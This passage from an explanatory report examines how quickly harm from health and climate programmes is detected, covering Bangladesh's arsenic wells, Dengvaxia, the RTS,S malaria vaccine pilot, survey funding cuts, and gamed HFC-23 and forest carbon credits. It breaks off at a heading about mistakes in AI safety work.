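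The cities had adopted the new message after 27% of the trials, and the results made surprisingly little difference. Cities adopted it 30% of the time when it had done significantly better than the old approach, and 25% of the time when it appeared to have done worse. Some of those apparent failures were probably due to chance, so adopting the message was not always a mistake, but the gap should have been much larger if evidence had guided the decisions. Forgetfulness does not seem to explain this, because 14 of the 15 staff members who reported remembering a result remembered it correctly.

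Adoption depended far more on whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial. If it had, staff only needed to change the wording, and they adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases. If the trial had introduced an entirely new message, they kept it in 6 of 52. DellaVigna and colleagues blame inertia. Sending the successful new messages again was not part of anyone's routine, though nobody had decided against them. The cities gained about a third of the improvement they would have got by adopting every message that worked.

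Inertia is a worrying explanation for anyone who hopes that harmful programmes will stop, because an established programme has staff, a budget and a place in the routine, and will carry on unless somebody acts. Officials would presumably take a rise in child deaths more seriously than a fall in parking fine payments. WHO's 2013 handbook nevertheless kept its advice on fluids even though WHO had the FEAST results. The same handbook did change its advice on severe malaria after a 2010 trial showed that artesunate was a better drug. Kiguli and colleagues found the contrast puzzling. One possible reason is that switching drugs still lets doctors treat the child, whereas withholding fluids means doing less for a child who may be dying.

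The record is therefore stronger evidence that trials can reveal harm in time than that people usually stop once they know of it. FEAST and Pemba both exposed harm among a few thousand or tens of thousands of children, before many more were put at risk. The speed of the response depended on who had to decide. A safety committee could halt a trial at once and a charity evaluator could change its list within months, but WHO needed five years.

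### When the trials are old

A funder may also keep relying on a trial after the conditions that produced its result have changed. In 2025 and 2026, GiveWell reviewed some of its past grants, including grants for vitamin A supplementation, which gives young children capsules to reduce their risk of death from infection. The case for the capsules rests on old trials. If fewer children are short of vitamin A now than during those trials, or if fewer die of the infections that the vitamin helps them survive, each capsule does less good than the trials suggest.

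Repeating the trials would be harder than running the originals. As child death rates fall, it takes a larger and more expensive trial to check whether a programme still helps reduce them. For a supplement that cuts deaths by a tenth, the formula gives about 73,000 children per group where 2% of young children die each year, and about 297,000 where 0.5% do. Researchers would also have to withhold a recommended supplement from half the children.

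A funder can more cheaply check the assumptions that connect an old trial to a new grant. Surveys can show how many children received the capsules and how many would have got them anyway, and blood tests can show how common the deficiency is. If the results are disappointing, GiveWell can lower its estimate and move its money, much as it did with No Lean Season. But the evidence on deaths, which the capsules are meant to prevent, still has to come from trials of children who are now adults.

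## What monitoring has found after health programmes were rolled out

Many health programmes reach millions of people without a large trial, and others follow trials that were too short or too small to reveal every harm. People then have to detect any harm by examining patients, hospital records or surveys. In Bangladesh, it took about twenty years to discover that tube wells installed to provide safe drinking water were exposing people to arsenic.

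### Arsenic in the tube wells of Bangladesh

Until the 1970s, people in Bangladesh mostly drank from ponds and other surface water, and the bacteria in it made infants and young children dangerously ill. UNICEF worked with the government to install tube wells, which are narrow pipes, usually less than 200 metres deep, with a hand pump on top. The well water was clear, but in many places it contained naturally occurring arsenic from the ground.

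Nobody tested the wells in Bangladesh for arsenic because experts did not yet recognise it as a problem in water supplies, and the standard tests left it out (Smith, Lingas and Rahman, 2000, *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh*). Monitoring people's health would not have revealed the problem for years, because skin lesions from arsenic typically appear about ten years after a person starts drinking the water, and cancers after more than twenty. In a part of northern Chile that also had arsenic in its water, cancer deaths kept increasing for 40 years after the highest exposures began.

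The first clue came from India in 1983, when K.C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified patients from West Bengal with dark patches on their chests and arms and hard growths on their palms and soles. Doctors ruled out other causes, tested the patients' drinking water and found arsenic. By 1987 they had seen several patients from Bangladesh. But according to *Nutritional Status among the Children of Age Group 5-14 Years*, nobody anticipated the same problem in Bangladesh until 1993, although the two places share a border and similar geology. WHO raised the possibility that year, and government engineers found arsenic in four wells in one village.

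Detection therefore took about two decades from the start of the UNICEF programme, and doctors across the border already knew about the danger for the second of those decades. Once somebody looked, it was fairly easy to identify arsenic as the cause, because few other things cause growths like these and a water test could confirm the diagnosis. The internal cancers have no such distinguishing features, so if arsenic had caused only those, doctors could not have recognised the cause from their patients and the discovery might have taken much longer.

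By 1997, four years after the engineers' discovery, UNICEF was reporting that it had passed its goal of giving 80% of the population access to "safe" drinking water. It measured access by counting wells and taps, including the poisoned wells.

In 1998 the British Geological Survey collected 2,022 water samples from 41 districts. Of these, 35% exceeded Bangladesh's limit of 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre, which is five times WHO's recommended maximum. The Survey estimated that 21 million people were drinking water above the national limit, and about twice as many were drinking water above WHO's. Smith and colleagues give a range of 35 to 77 million people at risk, but the top figure is roughly the whole population of the affected districts, including people whose wells were clean.

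The American National Research Council concluded that drinking water containing 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre could easily carry a cancer risk of 1 in 100. If 21 million people drank water at that level all their lives, about 210,000 would get cancer from it. Many wells contained far more arsenic, and at 500 micrograms per litre about one person in ten may eventually die of cancer. The wells were meant to prevent deaths from diarrhoea, but Smith and colleagues do not estimate how many they prevented, so their figures can't show whether the wells did more harm than good.

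By the time anyone understood the danger, no single organisation could have stopped the programme. UNICEF had reduced its support in the 1980s because private firms were installing millions of wells, and three-quarters of the wells were privately owned by the time Smith and colleagues wrote. Families could often avoid further exposure simply by switching to a neighbour's clean well. Most of the arsenic that the body can readily release leaves in the urine within a week. But switching does not remove the cancer risk from years of drinking contaminated water, and it is hard to persuade healthy people that clear water is poisonous.

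Smith first advised WHO on arsenic in Bangladesh's drinking water in 1997. Three years later, a rapid intervention team had reached only a few hundred villages. Smith and colleagues thought it had been a mistake to delay action for thorough research and planning. They also warned that a filter that removes half the arsenic for two years achieves nothing if it delays clean water by a year, because people swallow the same total amount.

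A large testing campaign ran from 2001 to 2004. *Impact on arsenic exposure of a growing proportion of untested wells* reports that testers painted 1.4 million contaminated wells red and 3.5 million others green. Around 2012, about 12% of households were still drinking water above the national limit. *Cutaneous Malignancy due to Arsenicosis in Bangladesh* cites a similar estimate of 22 million people, including 5.6 million whose water had more than four times the permitted arsenic. The number had fallen less than one might hope, partly because the population had grown. People also kept installing wells after the campaign, and a growing share of wells had never been tested.

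### A vaccine that was dangerous for some children

Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, and a person's second infection is more likely to be severe than the first. Sanofi's vaccine, Dengvaxia, was risky for children who had never had dengue because it seems to act like a symptomless first infection, so their first real infection can be as dangerous as a second. It gives strong protection to children who have already had dengue.

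The Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren against dengue in 2016 without testing them for past infection. In 2017 Sanofi said that children who had never been infected should not receive the vaccine, and the programme stopped. By then about 830,000 children had received it.

The harm came to light within two years because Sanofi was still following the participants in its earlier trials, including those who had received a placebo. *Dengue Vaccine*, the 2021 recommendations of an American advisory committee, reports the risk of hospitalisation for children with no past infection. Vaccinated children had 0.77 times the risk of unvaccinated children in the first two years and 2.64 times the risk in the third, after which the ratio declined. These estimates are all very uncertain, but a study that stopped after two years would have shown no sign of danger. In FEAST, by contrast, the extra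 deaths from rapid fluids came within 48 hours.

The trials had shown a possible sign of harm before 2017. *Safety Overview of a Recombinant Live-Attenuated Tetravalent Dengue Vaccine* pooled their third-year results and found that vaccinated children under nine were 58% more likely to go to hospital with dengue than unvaccinated children, although the difference could have been due to chance. Among those aged nine and over, the vaccine halved the risk. Older children are more likely to have had dengue already, so the difference between age groups partly reflected past infection. Giving the vaccine only to older children kept it from many of the children it could harm, but did not protect a ten-year-old who had never had dengue.

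*Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* assumes that 15% of the vaccinated Filipino children, about 125,000, had never been infected with dengue. In the trials, the vaccine raised the risk of severe dengue by 132% for such children and cut it by 84% for previously infected ones. Without the vaccine, previously infected children had 2.76 times the risk of never-infected children. If an unvaccinated, never-infected child has one unit of risk, vaccinating 100 children adds 15 × 1.32, or about 20 units, and removes 85 × 2.76 × 0.84, or about 197. So over five years the vaccine prevents about ten severe cases for each one it causes.

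That is a large net benefit, so the programme probably did more good than harm overall. It could have done more harm than good in a country with less dengue, because on the same figures the vaccine causes more severe cases than it prevents once about 64% of the children have never been infected.

These calculations rest on uncertain estimates. The American committee put the relative risk of severe dengue in never-infected children at 2.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 12.56, so the trials alone could not rule out that the vaccine protected them. Because second infections are known to be dangerous, harm is much more likely than it would appear from the interval alone. The evidence of benefit is firmer. *Efficacy, Immunogenicity, Safety, and Evidence Independence of CYD-TDV and TAK-003 Dengue Vaccines*, a 2026 review, cites six years of follow-up in which severe dengue was 85%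 less common with vaccination among previously infected participants aged nine and over.

Stopping the programme protected children who had not yet been vaccinated, but it could not undo the vaccination of those who had. Nobody knew which of the vaccinated children were at risk. *Identification of prior dengue-naïve Dengvaxia recipients with an increased risk* describes a later attempt to identify them from blood samples. Among recipients who had developed a fever, 10 of the 23 whom the researchers classed as previously uninfected had symptomatic dengue, compared with 7 of the 53 classed as previously infected. This suggests that the test can identify children who need closer care. The comparison does not measure the harm done by the vaccine, because the previously uninfected children might have had more dengue even without it.

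Stopping also had a downside. *Safety of a tetravalent live dengue virus vaccine in children* follows a group in the province of Cebu who received only one of their three doses, and most vaccinated children in the country were probably in the group that benefited. In 2019 the Philippines recorded more than 414,000 dengue cases and 1,546 deaths. A narrower correction was possible. *Efficacy of Dengue Vaccines in the Prevention of Severe Dengue in Children* reports that from September 2018 the recommendation was to vaccinate only people aged nine to 45 with evidence of a past infection. But by then many Filipino parents had lost confidence in vaccines generally. If a child misses a measles vaccine because of Dengvaxia, the mistake has harmed that child too, and no change to the dengue programme can prevent that.

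### Checking a warning about the malaria vaccine

The main trial of RTS,S, the first licensed malaria vaccine, ran from 2009 to 2014 in seven African countries. It found signs of possible harm before the vaccine was rolled out, and officials had to find out whether the vaccine was really causing harm.

*Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* reports 21 cases of meningitis in the two vaccine groups and one in the control group, which was half their combined size, among children who joined the trial at 5 to 17 months old. If the vaccine had no effect on meningitis, a split that uneven would occur by chance in about one in 600 trials. But researchers check many outcomes in a trial, and among 100 unrelated outcomes, at least one would show such a gap by chance about 15% of the time.

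Cerebral malaria, which affects the brain, was also more common in vaccinated children, and 2.4% of vaccinated girls died, compared with 1.3% of girls in the control group. There was reason to doubt that the vaccine was responsible, because the cases did not cluster in the days after a dose and the infants in the trial had no excess of meningitis. But if the difference in girls' deaths was real, vaccinating a million girls would cause about 11,000 more deaths.

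In 2015 the European Medicines Agency gave the RTS,S malaria vaccine a favourable opinion, and WHO recommended large pilots before wider use. Health services could not have established whether the vaccine was safe by collecting doctors' reports of side effects. Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* that a doctor who sees meningitis several months after a vaccination is unlikely to connect the two. Reports could also create a false alarm. Children get most doses of RTS,S at ages when they get no other vaccine, so a coincidental illness at eight months might be reported as a possible side effect where RTS,S was in use but not elsewhere.

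*Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes how health ministries divided parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi into 158 areas of about 100,000 people each and chose by lottery which would start vaccinating in 2019 and which would wait. Staff at 18 hospitals learned to diagnose meningitis and cerebral malaria by the same rules, using spinal fluid where they could. Networks of villagers reported children's deaths, and interviewers then visited the families.

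Among children young enough to have had at least one dose, deaths in the vaccinating areas were about 8% lower than would have been expected without the vaccine. The raw counts for this group were similar, with 2,386 deaths in the vaccinating areas and 2,362 in the waiting areas. But among children of other ages, who could not have had the vaccine, there were about 10% more deaths in the vaccinating areas (4,419) than in the waiting areas (4,031). The vaccinating areas evidently had more child deaths to begin with, or reported them more fully, so without the vaccine about 2,590 deaths would have been expected in the eligible group there. Asante and colleagues, who weighted the three countries separately, put the reduction at 7%.

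By April 2021 more than 650,000 children had received a dose of the RTS,S malaria vaccine. Vaccination had no visible effect on the balance of deaths between girls and boys, and the rate of meningitis was, if anything, lower in the vaccinating areas. The pilot could not fully rule out that the vaccine caused cerebral malaria, because the confidence interval ran from 39% fewer cases to 74% more. Among children old enough for three doses, hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 32% and deaths by 9%. WHO recommended the vaccine for wide use in October 2021. *Sustained efficacy of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine over 50 months of follow-up* cites a 13% fall in deaths over the full four years of the pilot.

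Children in the waiting areas went without the vaccine while this answer was being gathered, and some may have died as a result. Those areas recorded 1,631 deaths in the age group eligible for three doses. If the vaccine had cut deaths there by 9% as well, about 150 fewer children would have died in two years, though the confidence interval runs from none to about 290. According to *POST introduction evaluation (PIE) of the malaria vaccine*, Ghana was extending the vaccine to its waiting areas in March 2023, nearly four years after vaccination began in the first areas.

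The harm outside the pilot could have been much larger. In the original trial, four doses prevented about 40 hospital admissions for malaria per 1,000 children, so each million children who missed the vaccine would have had about 40,000 more admissions. Earlier approval would not have got the vaccine to all of them, since Asante and colleagues expected it to remain scarce for years even after WHO's recommendation.

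It was reasonable to spend time on a pilot to find out whether the vaccine killed girls, particularly as a scandal could have damaged trust in other vaccines if it did. The long preparation is harder to defend. Almost four years passed between the European opinion and the pilot's first dose, compared with two and a half years from that dose to WHO's recommendation. Governments could have saved more time by starting the pilot earlier than by accepting weaker evidence.

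### Why some harms take longer to find

The RTS,S researchers knew which harms to look for, so they could train hospital staff to diagnose them and calculate in advance how many cases they would need. Nobody in Bangladesh had that advantage in the 1970s. Testing a well for arsenic is far easier than running a vaccine pilot in three countries, but there was no reason to do it until somebody identified arsenic as a danger. Even after Saha's patients made the danger known in Calcutta, ten years passed before anyone confirmed it in a Bangladeshi well.

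Hospital admissions alone would not have revealed Dengvaxia's harm, even to officials who knew what to look for. If the trials' figures held in the Philippines, severe dengue would have fallen by about 71% among vaccinated children overall while more than doubling among those who had never been infected. To detect the harm, researchers needed unvaccinated children for comparison and a way to separate children who had already had dengue from those who had not. Sanofi's trials provided both, though the second came late.

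The claim that evidence of harm in health work usually arrives in time is therefore too strong for programmes that start without plans for such a comparison. It holds best when a trial has already raised a suspicion and someone funds the follow-up. Schellenberg and colleagues note that the hospital and village monitoring for RTS,S took substantial staff and money over several years. Few programmes get anything like that level of monitoring, and most depend on whatever data a country already collects.

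### Who pays for the data

In many poor countries, much of that data comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), in which interviewers visit a sample of households and ask about births, deaths, illness and health care. The American aid agency USAID launched the programme in 1984. By 2024 it had supported more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries, according to The DHS Program's *Measuring Progress* (2024).

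The United Nations Population Division relies on these surveys to estimate births and deaths. According to *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), a meeting report from the population research organisation PRB, they supply 16% of the data on deaths of children under five worldwide and 57% in the least developed countries. In some countries, 80% to 90% of all the input data come from them. Without the surveys, a government there could be as badly informed as the district in the invented bed net example would be without its register.

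However, the surveys would probably not have exposed any of the harms in this section. Counting children's deaths reveals little about cancers in adults, and national figures would have hidden the damage from Dengvaxia. The surveys are also too small to detect modest changes. If a survey covers 10,000 births and 5% of the children die before the age of five, it records about 500 deaths. The death rates in two such surveys would have to differ by about 12% before chance became an unlikely explanation, and by more in practice because interviewers visit households in clusters. The 9% fall in deaths in the RTS,S pilot would have been too small to distinguish from chance. The surveys are more useful for spotting large reversals and for checking whether children sleep under nets or receive vaccines.

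In February 2025 the Trump administration ended American funding for the programme. *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026) reports that the administration cancelled a $236.8 million contract due to run until 2029 and halted more than two dozen surveys. ICF, the company that runs the programme, kept the website online. But PRB's *2025 DHS Meeting Report* (2025) states that ICF stopped approving new users and adding new data, so some finished work was inaccessible.

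The Gates Foundation replaced part of the funding that July. Its grant record, *ICF Incorporated, L.L.C* (2025), lists $39.4 million over 35 months, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The Gates grant averages about $13.5 million a year, compared with roughly $47 million a year under the cancelled contract. Other donors and the countries themselves also pay for individual surveys, so this comparison does not measure the fall in total spending.

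The rescue has kept a smaller programme going. ICF has restored access to the archive, and The DHS Program still provides the data free. PRB reports that by May 2026 the programme had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way. Countries that had never depended on USAID carried on without interruption, but others were still looking for money. Jerving adds that some had postponed their surveys.

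ICF has also paused its regular revision of the core questionnaire. The pause may matter more than it seems, because interviewers only record what someone has decided to ask about. Similarly, the people who tested the first tube wells could only find the contaminants they had decided to test for.

The American government may return as a smaller funder. In the summer of 2026 the State Department invited proposals for new kinds of population surveys. Mather's *New State Department Funding Opportunity on Population-Based Surveys and Surveillance* notes that the department offered up to $80 million over five years and named the DHS as a platform to build on. The department's priorities included HIV, malaria and nutrition but not family planning, long a central subject of the DHS. Initial proposals were due on 15 September. *The Advancing Global Health Annual Program Statement (AGH/APS) Mechanism*,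 an analysis from late 2026 by the health policy group KFF, found that the department had not yet publicly announced any awards.

The Gates grant runs out in 2028, and the foundation has had little success attracting other donors. A United Nations task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027, which would leave governments a little over a year to agree on one and find the money.

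## How quickly climate measures show that they have failed

How soon officials can see that a climate measure has failed depends on whether they look at the reductions a single project claims, a country's total emissions, or the planet's temperature. Project owners report their reductions every year, but they earn money from good results. Governments also count national emissions every year, but many policies and events affect the total. Temperature is closest to what people care about, but it takes decades to show whether a policy has worked.

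### Waiting for the temperature

The world has warmed by about 0.2°C a decade since the 1970s, and natural variation can move the average for a single year by about as much. Suppose countries cut emissions enough to halve the rate of warming. Ten years later the world would be 0.1°C cooler than without the cuts, a gap that one warm year could hide. After thirty years the gap would be 0.3°C, which is easier to detect.

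Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund (2020), in *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation*, estimated how long it would take for emissions cuts to visibly affect global temperature. They used a simple climate model to calculate temperatures under standard emissions scenarios, then added the natural ups and downs from 32 runs of a much more detailed model. They counted the effect of a cut as visible from the first year in which the scenarios with and without the cut were statistically distinguishable in at least 21 of the 32 simulated futures.

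If the world made strong emissions cuts, broadly in line with the Paris Agreement, instead of letting emissions grow fast, the difference in temperature would become visible in 2035. If the alternative were a middle path, the difference would not be visible until 2046, although the two temperature curves start to separate around 2025. In up to a third of the simulated futures, the wait would be longer. An earlier study, Tebaldi and Friedlingstein's *Delayed detection of climate mitigation benefits* (2013), similarly put the wait at 25 to 30 years after emissions start to differ.

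A government that judged its climate policies by temperature could easily abandon a good one. Samset and colleagues cite simulations by Jochem Marotzke in which the world makes very strong cuts in emissions. In over a third of them, the world still warms faster between 2021 and 2035 than in the previous 15 years. A run of cool years could also make a useless policy look successful.

The exact dates depend on the test for a discernible response. *Uncertainty in near-term temperature evolution must not obscure assessments of climate mitigation* (Lanson, Pfleiderer and colleagues, 2022) questions the test Samset's team used. A stricter test, requiring a clear difference in 90% of the simulated futures, would give later dates.

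For carbon dioxide, the delay matters less than it seems, because emissions are a good proxy for the warming they cause. The gas's concentration in the air also varies little naturally, so a change in emissions can be detected there much sooner than in temperature. Samset and colleagues advise judging progress by emissions and concentrations for the next few decades.

Emissions are a worse guide when a measure has opposing effects. Burning coal and oil releases sulphur, which forms particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Removing the sulphur makes the air healthier but the planet warmer, so officials who looked only at sulphur emissions would record a success and miss the warming. In the model used by Samset's team, ending all human sulphur emissions in 2020 would cause visible extra warming by 2026, sooner than ending emissions of any other pollutant they tested would have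 a visible effect.

### Factories that made extra waste

Carbon credits caused the best-documented backfire in climate policy. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide. Under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they kept out of the air by destroying the gas. Governments and companies in richer countries bought the credits and counted them towards their own emissions targets.

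The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), a campaign group, reported that destroying HFC-23 cost as little as $0.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits sold for an average of about $16 between 2005 and 2008. The UN counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory could spend about $2,300 on destroying a tonne of the gas and sell the credits for about $187,000.

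If a factory produced 20 kilograms of HFC-23 with each tonne of refrigerant, destroying that waste earned it 234 credits, worth about $3,700 at these prices. The UN's climate body, the UNFCCC, acknowledged in its *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant itself. The mechanism's board had tried to prevent abuse by excluding new factories. But an existing factory could still make more refrigerant than its customers needed, or run its equipment in a way that produced more waste.

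To earn credits, factories had to report how much gas they produced and destroyed, so outsiders could check how they behaved when no credits were available. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) found, in data from the registered projects, that factories made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. The Environmental Investigation Agency reported that two factories reduced their waste in such periods and increased it once they could earn credits again. Several others made almost exactly as much refrigerant each year as the rules allowed them to claim for. Demand for refrigerators is unlikely to explain that pattern. Researchers could also compare the same factory's output with and without credits, so they did not need to find a similar factory for comparison.

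Whether the scheme raised total emissions depends on how buyers used the credits. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, estimate that 68% of the HFC-23 credits they could check represented real reductions. On that estimate, for every 100 credits, a factory would have released the equivalent of 68 tonnes of carbon dioxide without the scheme. With the scheme, it produced and destroyed 100 tonnes' worth. Its emissions fell by 68 tonnes, but the credits let their buyers emit 100 tonnes more than their targets otherwise allowed. If they did, total emissions rose by 32 tonnes.

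Carbon Market Watch (2011), another campaign group, counted 288 million HFC-23 credits issued by May 2011, about half of all the mechanism's credits. At the same rate, the extra emissions would be about 90 million tonnes. This estimate is rough because the 68% comes from a handful of factories.

### How long it took to stop the credits

Researchers had published doubts about these projects by 2007, according to Calel's comment on Schneider's paper (2011). In 2010 campaigners asked the UN to revise the crediting method. The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, defended it, but an investigation confirmed major loopholes and the scheme's board suspended the method that year. According to Carbon Market Watch's *The Latest on HFC-23*, even a very strict new method would apply to a factory already in the scheme only when it renewed its crediting period. The board eventually revised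 the method, but by then demand for the credits had fallen so far that most factories had stopped issuing them and never used the new method.

Calel thinks the board had a deeper problem than poor information. Even if it knew exactly how the scheme did harm, it could not credibly threaten to stop granting credits. Suppose an owner will build a factory only if the board grants credits for using equipment that destroys its waste. The factory would emit 100 tonnes without the equipment and 10 tonnes with it. The board would prefer no factory, but once the factory exists, a board that cares about the climate will grant the credits to prevent the other 90 tonnes. The owner can predict this and builds the factory.

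The European Union could stop the payments by refusing to accept the credits. EUbusiness (2010) reported in November that the European Commission had proposed banning them from the EU's carbon market, and the Commission adopted the ban in June 2011. According to IISD, a policy research institute, the ban took effect in January 2013, with four more months allowed for credits from existing projects. That was about six years after the first published doubts, and more than a year and a half after the Commission adopted the ban. WHO took a similar time, five years, to change its advice on rapid fluids.

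The same thing happened in Russia under a related UN scheme. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes research by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss on Russian chemical plants, whose output of the waste gases HFC-23 and SF6 rose sharply between 2008, when the plants began to earn credits, and 2013. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) adds that the plants did not make correspondingly more of their main product. Probst and colleagues estimate that only 16% of the SF6 credits they could check were real. Schneider and Kollmuss published their findings in 2015, too late to stop any of this, but officials had known since at least 2010 that credits could encourage factories to make more waste.

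Governments could have paid to have the gas destroyed without allowing anyone to emit more in return. Schneider suggested doing this through an international fund, and Calel thought it might be the best option if the board could not make its threats believable. But in July 2024 the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024) warned that talks about paying for the destruction of old refrigerants were again focusing on carbon credits.

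The climate damage is easier to repair than most of the harm in the health cases. A tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage wherever it comes from, so a government that accepted a million false credits can largely make up for them if it is willing to pay to cut another million tonnes soon afterwards.

### Forests that were in less danger than claimed

Forest projects earn credits for trees that nobody cut down, so their results have to be estimated, whereas a factory can meter its waste gas. Under REDD+, developers predict how much forest would disappear without their project, usually from past losses in a nearby "reference area". They then claim credit for the difference between the predicted loss and the actual loss. If they predict a loss of 1,000 hectares and the project area loses 200, they can sell credits for 800 hectares. But if similar unprotected forest lost only 280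 hectares, the project saved only 80.

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) looked for better comparisons for 26 project sites in six countries. For each site, they combined unprotected areas under similar pressure, weighting them so that the combination had lost forest at about the same rate as the site before the project began. They then compared losses after the project started. This combination, called a synthetic control, is less reliable than a comparison group chosen by lottery, but it uses what happened to other forests, whereas developers typically fixed their predictions for ten years.

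Only six of the 26 sites showed convincing evidence of reduced deforestation. The projects with enough data had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but West's team estimated that only about 6% represented real emission reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits to offset their emissions, nearly three times the amount the projects had saved. Some developers may have inflated their predictions to earn more, while others may have expected forest loss to continue as before.

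People in the industry replied that the independent studies used global satellite maps, which might miss deforestation that a project's own maps would pick up. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*. In 36 project areas, the global map recorded more deforestation than the projects' own maps, so it was not missing losses there. The reference areas were a better explanation, because they were usually easier to reach than the project areas and had already lost more forest, which suggests that they were also at greater risk of deforestation.

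Swinfield's team combined six evaluations of 44 projects. Thirty-six had less deforestation than their comparison areas, but together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much benefit as the evidence supported. A few very large projects produced much of that excess, and the typical project claimed about four times what it achieved. These findings are more hopeful than West's, but the two conflict less than they seem to, because West's team counted only statistically significant reductions as convincing, and many of the 36 were too small or uncertain to qualify.

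*Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (2026) concludes that hidden differences between project and comparison areas could not account for the gap. It could test this for only 23 projects, so the conclusion might not hold for the others.

Most of these projects therefore seem to have helped a little, but the credits may still have done harm. Jones and Lewis (2023) argue in *Forest carbon offsets are failing* that such offsetting is making climate change worse. They are right about any company that bought credits instead of cutting its own emissions. If a company buys 107 credits and only 10 are real, it has emitted 97 tonnes that nobody offset. But a company that would not have cut its emissions anyway has at least paid for some forest protection. Julia Jones, who later worked on Swinfield's study, told the University of Cambridge that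 bad credits do not necessarily mean bad projects.

Carbon credits have also fallen short outside forestry. Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects and estimate that 812 million of the 972 million credits issued did not represent real emissions reductions. For fuel-saving cookstoves, they estimate that 11% of the credits were real. In one of the studies behind that figure, about half of 187 Indian households received new stoves by lottery, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much wood they burned. Of the households that received a new stove, 40% also kept using their old one.

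Probst's team found no statistically significant benefit from Chinese wind farms or from changes to forest management in the United States, so they counted it as zero. That may be slightly too low if there was a small real benefit, and the review covers only about a fifth of all credits. Even so, the notorious HFC-23 projects scored best of the six types the team could measure. Outsiders could catch those factories because the factories published good data. The worse credits lasted longer partly because nobody had an equally simple way to check them.

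The organisations that issue credits have changed some of their rules. Verra and the Gold Standard, two of the largest, no longer accept new wind farms in most countries, though a newer programme, the Global Carbon Council, still does. In April 2026 the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reported that the first generation of REDD+ methods had largely gone but that their replacements faced major delays. Under the new rules, developers no longer choose the data, which removes one temptation to exaggerate. Swinfield and colleagues also want evaluators to check each project afterwards against truly comparable forests, before it receives credits.

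Buyers had already reacted, and by 2026 the market was worth about a quarter of its 2022 peak of $2 billion. The decline stopped many bad credits from being sold, but it also took money away from projects that were protecting forests.

### Looking for breaks in national emissions

Researchers can't assign national laws at random, but they can compare countries. In a 2024 *Science* paper, *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Annika Stechemesser and colleagues did this using a database of about 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced between 1998 and 2022.

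The researchers first searched for sudden falls in emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport that economic changes or trends in other countries could not explain. Then they checked which policies governments had introduced around the same time. They linked 63 large falls to policies, and found that combinations of measures often worked better than single ones.

The remaining policies did not necessarily fail. An efficiency standard might cut a sector's emissions by 1% a year while weather and economic growth move them up or down by 4%. After ten years, the standard would have cut emissions by almost 10% without causing a sudden fall in any single year. A policy can also be too recent to have had much effect, or apply to too small a part of a sector.

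The study is also a poor way to find policies that backfired, because it was designed to detect large reductions in emissions. A subsidy that slightly raised emissions would be missing from the 63 successes, along with hundreds of harmless or useful policies. Somebody would have to study that particular subsidy to establish that it did harm.

Such studies need good data, and the United States has cut back on collecting it, as it did with health surveys. The Environmental Protection Agency missed the April 2025 deadline for sending the national emissions inventory to the UN. That September it proposed to end compulsory reporting for most of the roughly 8,000 facilities and suppliers in its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, and to suspend reporting by much of the oil and gas industry until 2034. The White House's 2026 budget request would have ended NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory missions,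 which measure carbon dioxide from space. Congress rejected most of the request's proposed cuts to NASA's science.

Analysts can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from the fuel it burns, so they could still estimate the national total if the facility reports stopped. The reports matter more for finding out who is responsible. Nobody could have discovered from a national total that a particular factory made more waste when it could sell credits.

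### The climate mistakes that resemble those in AI safety

People in climate work can correct a mistake fastest when they can measure the gas at its source and somebody can refuse to pay. Even then, the EU took years to stop accepting HFC-23 credits. Forest credits lasted longer because the evidence depended on an estimate of how many trees would have been lost without the project, and the people who made that estimate profited from a high one.

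The broader effects of carbon credits are much harder to establish. A company that can buy cheap credits may put off replacing its boilers, or it may get used to paying for its emissions and decide to cut them. Probst and colleagues mention considerable debate over whether credits hinder or speed up other efforts. Researchers can compare companies that buy credits with companies that don't, but the buyers may care more about the climate to begin with. Finding out whether governments would have passed stricter laws without credits is even harder.

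It is also hard to tell whether a campaign has helped. The American groups that spent over a decade working for a cap-and-trade law may have prepared the way for later climate policies, or they may have helped make climate a partisan issue. A funder judging their work faces much the same problem as the foundation that paid for the hypothetical AI testing law.

Climate strategists have one advantage over that foundation, the yearly count of emissions. If emissions keep rising after 20 years of campaigning, the strategists have a reason to try something else, even though they can't prove that the campaign failed.

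## Which mistakes in AI safety work have been found, and how

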